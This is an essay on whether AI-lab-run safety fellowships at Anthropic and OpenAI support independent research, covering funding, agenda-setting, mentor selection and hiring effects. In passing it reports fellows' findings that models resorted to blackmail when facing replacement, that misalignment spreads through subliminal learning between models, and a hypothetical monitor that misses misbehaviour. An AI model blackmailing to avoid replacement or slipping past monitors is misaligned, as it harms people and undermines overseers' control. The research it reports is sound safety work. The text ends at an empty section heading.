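# Lab-run fellowships and the independence of AI safety research

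## What lab-run fellowships are and what independence means

A lab-run fellowship is a fixed-term, paid research position for which a frontier developer provides the funding, selects the fellows and mentors them, even if a nonprofit handles the administration. A frontier developer, or lab, is a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable AI models. The best-known lab-run fellowships bring people into AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing something their makers never intended. The work ranges from tasks close to engineering, such as testing whether a user can get a model to help with a cyberattack, to more basic science, such as tracing the internal steps a model took to reach an answer.

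Some people enter the field after a doctorate in machine learning, some publish work from their spare time until an employer notices, and others first spend a few months in a program under a mentor, the senior researcher who proposes or supervises their project. MATS is an outside program, meaning one run by an organization other than a lab. It pairs newcomers with senior researchers, some of whom work at labs. Astra is another outside program, which is funded and lasts five months in Berkeley, California. The nonprofit Constellation runs both Astra and a research center there for people working on AI safety and security.

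Google DeepMind and Meta take student interns into their research teams, and Google DeepMind researchers mentor in MATS. It is unclear whether either company also runs a safety fellowship for outsiders like those Anthropic and OpenAI advertise.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI programs

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program as a pilot in December 2024. Its reasons were that about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year had sped up work on its own safety priorities, and that the field needed more researchers, while many who wanted to switch into safety did not know how. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited applications for a Safety Fellowship, also a pilot. Its announcement mentions a stipend without giving the amount, so the figures come from *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.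 In the table, "compute" is the computing time that experiments use, and an API is the interface through which outside customers send requests to a company's model.

| | Anthropic, pilot | Anthropic, safety fellows in 2026 | OpenAI, first cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 4 months, extension possible | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 |
| Number of fellows | 10–15 planned | more than 200 since early 2025, over all cohorts | not stated |
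| Stipend | $2,100 a week | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week |
| Research money per fellow | about $10,000 a month | about $15,000 a month for compute | up to $15,000 a month for compute |
| Models and systems | public APIs and open-source models | mainly the same | API credits, no internal systems |
| Expected result | a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author | a public output, such as a paper | a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |
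| Constellation's part | not stated | applications, Berkeley workspace, program support | Berkeley workspace, applicants' questions |

A pilot fellow who stayed 26 weeks received $54,600 and could draw on about $60,000 of research money, for a total of about $115,000. A fellow on the 2026 terms receives about $67,000 over four months and has another $60,000 for compute, or roughly $127,000 in two-thirds of the time. Two hundred fellows at that rate would cost about $25 million. This estimate is rough because earlier cohorts had different terms and it excludes the mentors' time, which is probably the scarcest resource.

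Anthropic's stipend may have risen again. Its posting for economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027 offers $4,615 a week. Safety fellows who start that month could well receive the same amount, but the general announcement refers applicants to the job description for the figure. Constellation's Astra Fellowship offered $8,400 a month to the cohort that began in January 2026, close to Anthropic's original rate of $2,100 a week (about $9,100 a month), which Anthropic then raised by 83 percent.

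The program has also broadened. Anthropic designed the pilot mainly for mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety. By September 2026, USC Viterbi's careers office was recommending the program to students about to graduate, in *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). The program also no longer covers only safety. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic was recruiting for five workstreams: safety, security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successes), and economics and societal impacts. Possible projects for reinforcement learning fellows include building training environments that make Claude, Anthropic's model, more capable. Constellation supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic itself supports those on capabilities projects. An "Anthropic Fellow" therefore does not necessarily work on safety,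 and Anthropic does not break down its count of more than 200 fellows by workstream.

Anthropic has since added positions that are much more closely tied to the company. It advertises a Residency in which professors, founders and senior engineers work with frontier models for six weeks to six months, at a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting offers philosophers, lawyers and economists $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, with access to internal evaluation tools. A parallel track takes scientists and engineers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, Anthropic already uses datasets and evaluations from a pilot group of more than 20 such fellows in training Claude. These people are paid to work on the company's product, so they can hardly be considered independent researchers,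 although some of their work may serve safety.

The distinction between lab-run and outside programs is less clear than their names suggest. One team at Constellation supports Astra, the Anthropic fellowship and the OpenAI fellowship. Astra's mentor list includes two researchers from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, with a note that they take part through their own companies' fellowships. An applicant can therefore find the same building, support staff and some of the same mentors in all three programs. The programs differ in who pays and who selects the fellows, and those are the points to ask about.

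OpenAI's cohort has just begun, and the fellows' results are due at the end of the term. No paper, benchmark or dataset from it appears to be public yet, so for now any judgment of the program must rest on its terms and how it came about.

### OpenAI's launch

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media on April 6, 2026, hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The two journalists reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and that, in its US tax filings, it had dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities and deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), an OpenAI representative questioned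 whether existential safety was a real thing. Farrow pointed out the timing of the fellowship on social media. OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web wrote about it.

The timing alone proves little. A program with fixed dates, priority areas, mentors and a host in Berkeley takes weeks to arrange, so OpenAI must have started planning it earlier, though it may have chosen that day to announce it. The company knew that reporters were asking about its safety work, because its representative had replied to them, but this does not show that it knew the publication date or planned around it.

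The history of the teams is firmer ground. In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team, whose task was to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the company's compute over four years. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The AGI Readiness team went in October 2024, and a third, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, two months before the fellowship. (Leike moved to Anthropic, where he is among the fellowship's mentors, and Anthropic puts his endorsement at the top of its call for applications.)

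The Next Web observed that the fellowship has outsiders work on safety from outside the company and does nothing to rebuild OpenAI's internal capacity. That criticism holds whatever the reason for the date. A fellow with API credits and a five-month term cannot examine an unreleased model or argue against its release in an internal meeting, while a staff safety team can at least try to do both. However, OpenAI did not offer the fellowship as a replacement for its former teams. It said the purpose was to support "independent safety and alignment research" and to develop the next generation of talent.

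### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" in that sentence could mean several things. The fellows are external researchers without access to OpenAI's systems, so they are separate from the company in that sense. This doesn't settle whether they can study what they like, publish what they find or risk displeasing their sponsor. In practice, fellows can have some of these freedoms without the others, and much of the argument about lab-run fellowships goes wrong because the two sides have different freedoms in mind.

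Independence of question is the freedom to choose what to study, including questions the company would rather not see studied. Independence of finding is the freedom to publish a result even if it makes the company look bad. A person has independence of livelihood when their career does not depend on the company's approval. The research community as a whole has independence of the field when there are enough people, funds and employers outside the labs for somebody to check the labs' work.

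Mara, a hypothetical fellow, is a physicist who joins a four-month program at a lab. She most wants to find out whether the company has kept its published safety promises, but no mentor proposes that project. She picks the best one on offer, a test of a monitoring method that the company uses to catch misbehaving models. Over 200 trials, the monitor misses 60 cases of misbehavior, far more than the company had claimed. Her contract lets her publish without anyone's permission, and she does. Mara had full independence in what she reported but very little in what she studied. An outsider who saw only her paper, which is honest and unflattering to the company, would probably conclude that the fellowship was independent in every way.

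Separately, her livelihood may influence how she reports her results. Her stipend stops in week 17, and she hopes to get a job at the same company. Although nobody asks her to soften anything, she may describe a 30 percent miss rate as "room for improvement", perhaps without noticing why.

If Mara instead had a permanent university post to return to, and the company had the right to stop the paper, she could not lose her living over the result, but the paper might never be read. In either case, a university group with its own money might find the same weakness by building a similar monitor around a model whose parameters anyone can download. The public would then learn of the problem even if Mara's paper never appeared. An independent field can make up for much that individual fellows lack, so a verdict on one fellowship does not carry over to the field, or the other way round.

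The published terms affect these freedoms differently. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape them. OpenAI names priority areas in its announcement but doesn't specify who makes the final decision on topics or publication. Both companies expect fellows to produce something, and Anthropic expects it to be public, which helps independence of finding but doesn't guarantee it. On livelihood, the most telling detail is in an older posting from August 2025, in which Anthropic offered about two months and a possible four more, depending on how well the collaboration was going. Fellows in that round needed the company's good opinion to finish a project of the usual length. The later terms give everyone four months from the start. That removes this particular pressure, but new fellows almost certainly know that more than 35 percent of past fellows have gone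 on to full-time safety jobs at Anthropic.

### The worry and the access argument

Lab-run fellowships could skew AI safety research even if every mentor were sincere and no manager ever blocked a paper. Mentors would still propose projects that look promising from inside a company with a product and a plan. People who think the plan is reckless may never apply. Fellows learn which problems their supervisors admire, and some later supervise others. Each paper could be sound and useful, yet the field could still learn much more about how to make a lab's approach work than about whether that approach is acceptable.

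People made this case about technology companies and universities before the fellowships existed. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and critic of the industry, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that a few companies control the computing power and data that modern AI research depends on, and so have power over what academics study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. Neither work is evidence about a fellowship at Anthropic or OpenAI, but a fellow is, if anything, more exposed to a funder's influence than a professor, who usually keeps the post when the grant runs out.

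Fellows' work shows that labs do not pay only for flattering results. Anthropic reports that its fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from across the industry resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. But this finding is about how models behave, and a lab can publish many such findings without paying anyone to study its own conduct.

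Defenders of the fellowships argue that safety research needs resources outsiders often lack. In its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in very capable systems, so people who want to solve them need such systems to work on. Anthropic also says in its job postings that it expects the highest-impact AI research to be "big science", done by large teams on a few large efforts. On this view, outsiders without these resources are free to choose their own questions but will often study the wrong ones. The fellowships also bring people into the field. If a physicist who wants to switch fields cannot find a paid place with good supervision, she stays in physics rather than becoming an independent safety researcher, and the field has one fewer person to check anyone's work.

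I find no contradiction between the two arguments. Much depends on what Mara would have done without the fellowship and whether her question needed anything that only a lab has. The access argument fits the two main programs less well than it first seems to. OpenAI's fellows get no internal access, and Anthropic's safety fellows work mainly with tools that outsiders can also obtain. The companies chiefly supply money, compute and experienced supervisors. A foundation or a government could provide the first two, but supervisors are harder to replace because many of the people able to do the job already work at the labs.

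## Who chooses the research question

The mentors a lab provides also have a large say in what fellows study. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects for fellows to choose from, and OpenAI's fellows work closely with mentors from the company. In both programs, a topic can go unstudied even if no one forbids it.

### From priority list to project

Mara, the hypothetical physicist, wanted to know whether Anthropic had kept its published safety promises. Anthropic wants fellows to do empirical research that fits its overall priorities, and checking its own promises is not among the areas it lists. A mentor could still pitch such a project, but mentors are company researchers who will usually offer work that extends their own projects. A mentor who pitched Mara's question would have to supervise an inquiry into the decisions of colleagues and managers, probably with no training in that kind of inquiry.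 Most mentors would leave it out even if they felt no pressure from management to do so.

Suppose one mentor pitches the promises project anyway. The monitor test still has a clear method, data Mara can generate herself and a mentor who has published similar papers, while the promises project needs interviews and documents, some of which are internal. She has four months to produce something public, so a sensible fellow would choose the monitor test. If she insists on the promises project, her mentor may suggest replacing her question with a decent one that she can measure, such as how often the released model refuses requests that it should refuse under the company's policy.

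AI researchers outside fellowships also tend to study what is easy to measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this tendency biases the evidence available to governments, and gives the example of social prejudice in language models. Openly hostile statements about a group are easy to spot, and developers can train a model not to make them, but the model still expresses subtler prejudice in the words and ideas it associates with different people. A researcher with a short deadline has good reason to study the hostile statements rather than the subtler prejudice.

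Small disadvantages compound over these steps. In an invented example, an ordinary technical question has an 80 percent chance of getting past each of four points: the priority list, the pitch, the fellow's choice and the shaping of the project. A question about the company's conduct has a 60 percent chance at each. About 41 percent of the technical questions then become projects (0.8⁴), compared with 13 percent of the questions about conduct. A threefold gap can therefore build up even though most questions about conduct get past any single step.

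Labs also drop research questions for good scientific reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how the internal parts of a model produce its answers, had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team turned to problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI turn out well, and chose those it was best placed to solve. This is a reasonable judgment, and a university group might make the same one. Still, newcomers who want to attempt full reverse-engineering now have fewer experienced people to learn from. One team's change of direction has more effect on what newcomers can study when mentors work for fewer employers.

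Outside programs steer their fellows too. At MATS, applicants choose among "streams", each built around the research agenda of one or more mentors. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant's account of several programs, explains that people either come up with a project while applying or settle it with the mentor after acceptance. MATS expects fellows to become more independent as the program goes on. This arrangement leaves somewhat more room for a fellow's own idea than a choice among pitches does, but the mentor's agenda still sets the limits. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a member of the MATS team who gave money to another training program conceded that MATS selects people to fit established mentors. The writer considered MATS's ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, far too short for people who might start new lines of research,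 and thought they ideally need one to two years.

MATS's managers also adjust the overall mix of projects. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant and to support mentors in AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. Fellowships outside the labs therefore steer research too. But MATS has no model to sell and no record as a developer to defend, so its managers have less reason to avoid a question that would embarrass one particular company, though some of its mentors work at labs and may have more.

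The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, has gone furthest in leaving the choice to fellows, at least on paper. Its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) described fellows as carrying out a governance project "of their choice". In the *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), the same sentence said "under expert guidance" instead. The new wording may not reflect any change in practice. An applicant who cares about this could ask a former fellow whether they chose their own project.

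### What the priority lists leave out

The areas that Anthropic lists for its safety fellows and those that OpenAI lists for its fellowship overlap less than one might expect.

| Area | What researchers do in it | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | make models behave well when someone is trying to make them fail | both |
| Security and severe misuse | prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks and other serious abuse | both, in different words |
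| Scalable oversight | find ways to supervise AI work that people cannot easily check | Anthropic |
| AI control | build safeguards that hold even if the model works against them | Anthropic |
| Model organisms | create models with a known flaw in order to study the flaw | Anthropic |
| Mechanistic interpretability | work out how a model's internal parts produce its answers | Anthropic |
| Model welfare | ask whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral concern | Anthropic |
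| Agentic oversight | supervise AI systems that carry out tasks on their own | OpenAI |
| Safety evaluation and scalable mitigations | test models for dangerous behavior and find remedies that work at large scale | OpenAI |
| Privacy-preserving safety methods | make systems safer without exposing people's data | OpenAI |
| Ethics | study what developers and users of AI ought to do | OpenAI |

OpenAI's list of topics ends with "among others", and the company welcomes applicants from social science and human-computer interaction, so it may well accept topics that aren't listed. Anthropic's list is more specialized and closer to the work of its own research teams.

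Neither company lists theoretical work, such as proving what a training method can guarantee or defining precisely what it would mean for a model to have a goal. Anthropic's safety fellows do empirical research, and OpenAI is "especially interested" in work with an empirical basis. Theorists can go elsewhere. MATS runs a Theory track, as well as tracks in policy and governance and in strategy and forecasting. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* carried an announcement that the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman was founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and have 30 to 100 by September 2027. The gap in the labs' lists could be a sensible division of labor, since a lab's advantages are its models, compute and engineers, and someone writing proofs needs little of that.

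The companies' own conduct is a more serious omission. Neither list includes whether a lab keeps its commitments, how it decides that a model is safe enough to release, or whether it should be building more capable systems at all. Anthropic's separate economics and policy track comes closest to covering these questions. Its fellows may study labor markets, the resilience of society, AI governance and early warning signs of future risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. But these topics concern AI in general, and a fellow could study all of them without examining any decision Anthropic made.

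Unsurprisingly, companies do not advertise for people to investigate them. Large companies do pay accountants to audit their books, but the law usually requires this, and professional standards let the accountants decide what to check. No law requires a lab to run a fellowship, and no such standards let fellows decide what to study. This omission from fellowships would matter little if other people were paid to investigate the labs, so it is better evidence of what the field needs than of whether a particular fellowship is worth taking.

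Research that collects data directly from people, through methods such as interviews, surveys and behavioral experiments, is also scarce in AI safety, but lab money is probably not the main cause. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about these methods and interviewed 17. Respondents from every discipline considered such evidence valuable, though technical researchers tended to value it less. The most important obstacles were time, funding and access to participants. Many respondents also described tensions with their mentors, institutions or sectors.

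About 71 percent of the survey sample worked in universities, so academic researchers are neglecting research on people too, for reasons of their own. A lab's priority list can therefore reflect the habits of the field as well as the interests of the company. The interviewees had volunteered for a follow-up, so they were probably more sympathetic to research on people than the average safety researcher. A lab-run fellowship is unlikely to correct the imbalance, because recruiting participants and getting ethics approval can use up much of a four-month term.

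### What the word "safety" still tells an applicant

Business Today called the program an "AI Safety Fellowship" in its headline, but it also has reinforcement learning and ML systems tracks. For these two tracks, Anthropic wants people with strong engineering skills, including experience with distributed systems (programs that run across many machines at once), and an interest in training, evaluating and debugging large language models at scale. An applicant who wants to do safety research should therefore judge a placement by its track and the mentor's recent papers.

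Even projects within the safety track have very different beneficiaries. One earlier fellow developed a method that needs to see only a handful of attacks to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic calls this work a key component of the safeguards on models it released under ASL-3, one of its stricter safety standards. The project reduced a real danger and also helped the company release a product. Other fellows published an open-source tool for tracing the steps a model takes toward an answer, which researchers elsewhere can run on the models it supports.

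Safety measurements are similarly ambiguous. Casper and colleagues describe a systematic study of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless. Many tracked a model's general capabilities instead. A fellow could therefore spend four months raising a model's score on a "safety" benchmark and mostly make the model more capable. It helps to ask what a project would make safer if it succeeded, and whether the company would have paid for the same work without a safety program. Neither answer disqualifies the project, but together they show how much the fellowship adds to ordinary product development.

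### What studies of industry money show

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) measured the effects of company funding on AI research as a whole, using about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgments, so they missed any funding that researchers forgot or declined to mention. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

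| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | References that go to the ten most-cited fields | Average age of the work cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 77% | 4.79 years |
| Public or nonprofit body | 25,190 | 44 | 75% | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 72% | 5.03 years |

Company-funded papers have about twice the median citations of papers with public or nonprofit funding, but the differences in subject are small. Per 100 references, company-funded papers have five more in the ten favorite fields than papers with no named funder, and two more than publicly funded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that research with public or nonprofit funding was more theoretical, which is consistent with the gap in the labs' priority lists.

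Some of their headline results are weaker than they look. They report that 12 percent of company-funded papers have high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with public or nonprofit funding. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* recent papers have at least *h* citations each. It is 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for the much larger public and nonprofit group, so papers in the larger group needed more citations to count as high impact. The medians are a fairer comparison.

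The paper's title also claims "greater insularity". Company-funded papers cite one another slightly more than papers in general cite them, but this tendency is stronger in the other two groups. Gnewuch and Ruas take the correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations to mean that funding explains 13.3 percent of the variation, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives about 1.8 percent.

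For fellowships, the difference in attention may matter more than the small difference in topics. If fellows' papers attract citations as company-funded papers do, a mentor's choice of topic affects what many other people read and build on. But the data end in 2022, before either the Anthropic or the OpenAI fellowship existed, and the categories are so broad that Mara's monitor test and a study of broken promises might both count as computer science. The study also doesn't show whether companies changed anyone's research or funded people who already worked on popular subjects.

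*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could influence a field without changing anyone's research, through a mechanism called "industrial selection". The company funds the scientists in a varied group whose views and methods suit it, and then leaves them alone. Each scientist remains honest, but the funded ones publish more, rise in their field and eventually edit journals and review other people's papers. In one of the paper's examples, drug companies funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs against irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and the funding often helped make these researchers prominent.

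The same article describes companies supporting research that drew attention away from their products, even though the findings could be correct and important. Coca-Cola paid for studies of how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Limits on data can have a similar effect. In a current collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, four selected labs receive data about teenage users but may not request the specific content those teenagers saw, so researchers there cannot find out whether harmful posts affect teenagers, even though they are free to ask.

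Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from cases, most of them about social media, and do not measure how often any of this happens. They also oppose a complete separation between industry and universities, because collaboration gives researchers data they could not otherwise get. Industrial selection applies to lab-run fellowships almost by definition, since the company picks both the people and the available projects. The comparison with distracting research is weaker, because Coca-Cola's money directed attention away from soda, whereas Anthropic's fellows study the dangers of models like the ones it sells. The resemblance is that the fellows' research leaves out the company's decisions about what to build and when to release it.

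The comparison between technology and tobacco goes back further, to Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project*. As Casper and colleagues recount it, Abdalla and Abdalla asked readers to imagine thousands of health policy researchers at a conference funded largely by tobacco companies, then compared this with a major 2019 AI conference. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for or received money from a big technology company. This shows how common such ties already were before lab-run safety fellowships, though not which questions the professors would have chosen without them.

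Casper and colleagues also discuss work by Birhane and others, who read 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and noted the values each expressed. Values related to system performance far outnumbered those related to users' rights or ethical principles. So machine learning already strongly favored technical performance by the time the fellowships began, and new fellows may well bring that preference with them. None of these studies compares the topics of safety papers from labs with those from universities, which would test the worry about fellowships more directly.

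### Findings that embarrass developers

Two of the best-known projects by Anthropic fellows produced findings that are unwelcome to companies that develop AI. The first tested 16 models in simulated companies, where some resorted to blackmail, a type of behavior researchers call agentic misalignment. The models could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. The companies and their staff were fictional, so the tests showed what models can do under pressure but did not estimate how often it happens in real offices.

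The other project concerned subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Fellows had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering. The effect occurred only when teacher and student had the same base model, the model that developers start from before further training. This is a problem for developers, who often train models on text that other models wrote and rely on filters to remove anything harmful.

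Labs clearly pay for some unwelcome research, so the more careful worry is that they pay for too little of it. Suppose an independent funder would devote 20 percent of its projects to questions with potentially embarrassing answers, while a lab devotes 5 percent. With 200 fellows working on one project each, the lab would still fund ten such projects. It could justifiably be proud of them, but the field would have thirty fewer than if the independent funder had chosen the projects.

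It also matters whom a finding embarrasses. Blackmail by models from several developers is a problem for the whole industry, so it doesn't put any one company at much of a disadvantage. A company whose stated purpose is to make AI safe may benefit, because such results support its claim that the dangers are real and need research. Anthropic still took a risk, since critics and regulators can use the same results against it, and it deserves credit for making them public. A fellow's paper showing that one of the sponsor's safety claims was false would be stronger evidence that fellows can pursue questions that embarrass the sponsor and publish the answers.

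Lab-run research can also influence the questions asked by people whom the lab neither employs nor pays. SPAR, an outside program that matches newcomers with research mentors, listed a project for spring 2026 building directly on Anthropic's agentic misalignment work. Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed to find internal signs of the deceptive and power-seeking behavior that Anthropic had described, and to stop a model before it acts. This is a sensible use of a published result.

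### Auditing a project list

A reader can test the worry about agendas by using public lists and a spreadsheet to compare the research themes of lab-run fellowships with those of outside programs. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) provides a model for the outside half of that comparison. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four outside programs, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labeled each with its research themes. Garg saw each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth a newcomer's time.

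Anthropic directs readers to its Alignment Science Blog for a full list of fellows' projects. To compare these with projects from outside programs, a reader can give each project a theme, using the same labels for every program, and then record whom the worst plausible result would have hurt, which Garg's themes do not cover. That may be nobody in particular, AI developers in general, the sponsor's own models and safeguards, or the sponsor's reputation for honest and responsible conduct. For an outside program, any frontier developer takes the place of the sponsor. It is better to judge by the project's question than by its result, because a test that the company passed was still a risk for it. A second person should code some of the projects without knowing which program they came from, and the two should discuss their disagreements before counting anything.

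The projects that Anthropic describes in its call for applications are enough for a trial run.

| Project | Theme | Whom the worst plausible result would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in blockchain contracts | security | AI developers in general |
| Rapid blocking of new jailbreaks | security | nobody in particular; a failed method would go unused |
| Open-source tool for tracing a model's steps | interpretability | nobody in particular |
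| Agentic misalignment | model organisms | AI developers in general |
| Subliminal learning | model organisms | AI developers in general |

By this coding, three of the five projects could embarrass the industry, and none was aimed at Anthropic's own conduct. Another reader might disagree about the jailbreak project, since a failure could have exposed a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. The company chose these examples to attract applicants, so they are weak evidence about the fellows' work as a whole.

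Comparisons with outside programs need care because SPAR's list shows projects that mentors offered, while a list of fellows' projects leaves out pitches that nobody took up. MATS streams should be split by the mentor's employer, because some mentors work at the labs. MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, for example, describes a stream led by an Anthropic research engineer. The outside lists also include many projects that threaten no AI company. One project on SPAR's list is a search for lessons from other kinds of regulation that could apply to screening orders for synthetic DNA. If outside programs have as few projects on company conduct as the labs do, the habits of the field or a shortage of mentors who know how to do such work would probably explain the scarcity better than the sponsor's interests.

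A short list of projects can easily mislead. SPAR offered 137 projects in spring 2026. Suppose 4 of them, or about 3 percent, examined the conduct of a frontier developer. If the projects by a lab's fellows came from the same mix, there would still be a 41 percent chance of finding no such project among 30. With 200 projects, the chance would fall to about 0.3 percent. A reader who found none among 200 could dismiss luck as an explanation, but the fellows might simply have preferred other questions.

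## How selection and job prospects reward views

Fellows who prefer other questions may have arrived with that preference or acquired it during the program. A selection effect is a change in a group's mix of views caused by who applies, who gets in and who stays. An influence effect is a change in a person's views or choices caused by taking part. Selection alone can produce a program whose graduates mostly agree with its sponsor, even if the program influenced none of them.

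### How a group can lose its critics

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 people who could do safety research, 400 are critics of the labs. One in ten of the critics applies to a lab's fellowship, compared with one in five of the other 600. The lab has no preference between the two groups and admits a quarter of the applicants from each. Afterwards, 30 percent of the critics who were fellows stay on at the lab, compared with 60 percent of the other fellows.

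| Stage | Critics | Others | Critics' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Applicants | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| Fellows | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Those who remain | 3 | 18 | 14% |

The critics' share fell from 40 percent to 14 percent, though nobody changed their mind. The pool has two critics for every three other people. Critics are half as likely to apply, which leaves one for every three others, and half as likely to stay, which leaves one for every six, or about 14 percent. If the lab were also 20 percent less likely to admit a critic, the final share would be about 12 percent. In this example, a moderate bias in admissions reduces the critics' share much less than their own decisions not to apply or to leave.

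Influence could produce almost the same result. Suppose all 40 fellows stay and four of the ten critics adopt the lab's view. Six of the 40, or 15 percent, are then still critics. Someone who surveyed the group only at the end could not tell which of the two processes had occurred.

To separate the effect of selection from the program's influence, a researcher would have to survey all applicants about their views before the lab made its decisions, then again at the end of the program and perhaps a year later, including the people who left. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a good comparison group, because news about AI would affect their views as well as the fellows'. If the share of critics fell from 25 to 15 percent among fellows and from 25 to 22 percent in the comparison group, the program's influence would account for roughly seven of the ten points. In a cohort of 32,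 one person equals about three points, so the survey would need several cohorts. An outside body should hold the answers, since few people who want a job will tell the employer that they consider it reckless.

Anthropic publishes figures on its fellows' papers and jobs but no survey of their views before and after the program. OpenAI's fellows started only in September 2026. The size of the effects of selection and job prospects is therefore unknown at both programs, and most public evidence concerns how the companies choose people.

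### From the application to the mentor

Eligibility rules exclude some people before their views could matter. Anthropic's fellows need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the company does not sponsor visas. They must also be free to work 40 hours a week for four months. These rules are practical, but few people in Delhi or Nairobi can apply, and people there may well have different views about a handful of American companies building such powerful AI systems.

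Anthropic's stated criteria for fellows have moved closer to its hiring needs. For the pilot in December 2024, it looked for people excited about doing empirical safety research full-time, "including after the Fellowship". By August 2025, it also wanted people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", and its January 2026 posting used the same words. A physicist who wants a career scrutinizing the labs from a university would meet the December 2024 criterion but not the one added by August 2025.

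This criterion is soft, since it appears in a list of signs that somebody may be a good fit, and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they do not match the whole list. The company also has an ordinary reason for it, because a fellow on the 2026 terms costs well over $100,000 and an employer learns more from working with someone for four months than from an interview. Still, an applicant who reads the list can tell which answer Anthropic prefers. The criterion is also in tension with the pilot announcement, in which Anthropic called a diversity of perspectives important for developing safe AI. OpenAI asks for research ability, technical judgment and execution. It may hire fellows later, but its announcement does not mention a later job or ask applicants to want one.

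Anthropic collected written feedback from referees early in its August 2025 round, while applicants took a coding test, and telephoned referees during the final interviews. By default it contacted referees without warning applicants, though applicants could ask for notice. OpenAI also requires reference contacts, and MATS asks for two references, according to yeedrag. Anthropic wanted referees who could describe what the applicant is like to work with. That is a fair thing to ask, but the answers tend to favor people whose referees the mentors already know, and can count against somebody who fell out with a supervisor over a critical paper.

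The interviews give little opportunity to screen applicants by opinion. In August 2025 they consisted of a 90-minute coding test, a 55-minute coding interview, a 15-minute research discussion with the leader of an alignment team, and a five-hour project followed by a 30-minute review. Most of that time was spent on technical work, so an applicant who thinks Anthropic should not exist could get through nearly all of it without the subject coming up. It is most likely to come up on the application form, which asked why people wanted to take part, or in the research discussion, where the team leader may simply find ideas close to their own more promising.

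Mentor matching follows admission. Fellows in that round were to spend their first week in several project discussions before settling on a mentor and a topic. A mentor's goodwill can matter a lot at this point, even in an outside program. SPAR at first rejected yeedrag from every project, apparently through a misunderstanding about how selection worked. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch, and yeedrag then got a place.

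Some mentors work outside the sponsoring company. For example, Owain Evans, who does not work at Anthropic, co-supervised the project on subliminal learning. A fellow with a mentor like him finishes the program with at least one senior referee whose job does not depend on the company.

### The 1.6 percent acceptance rate

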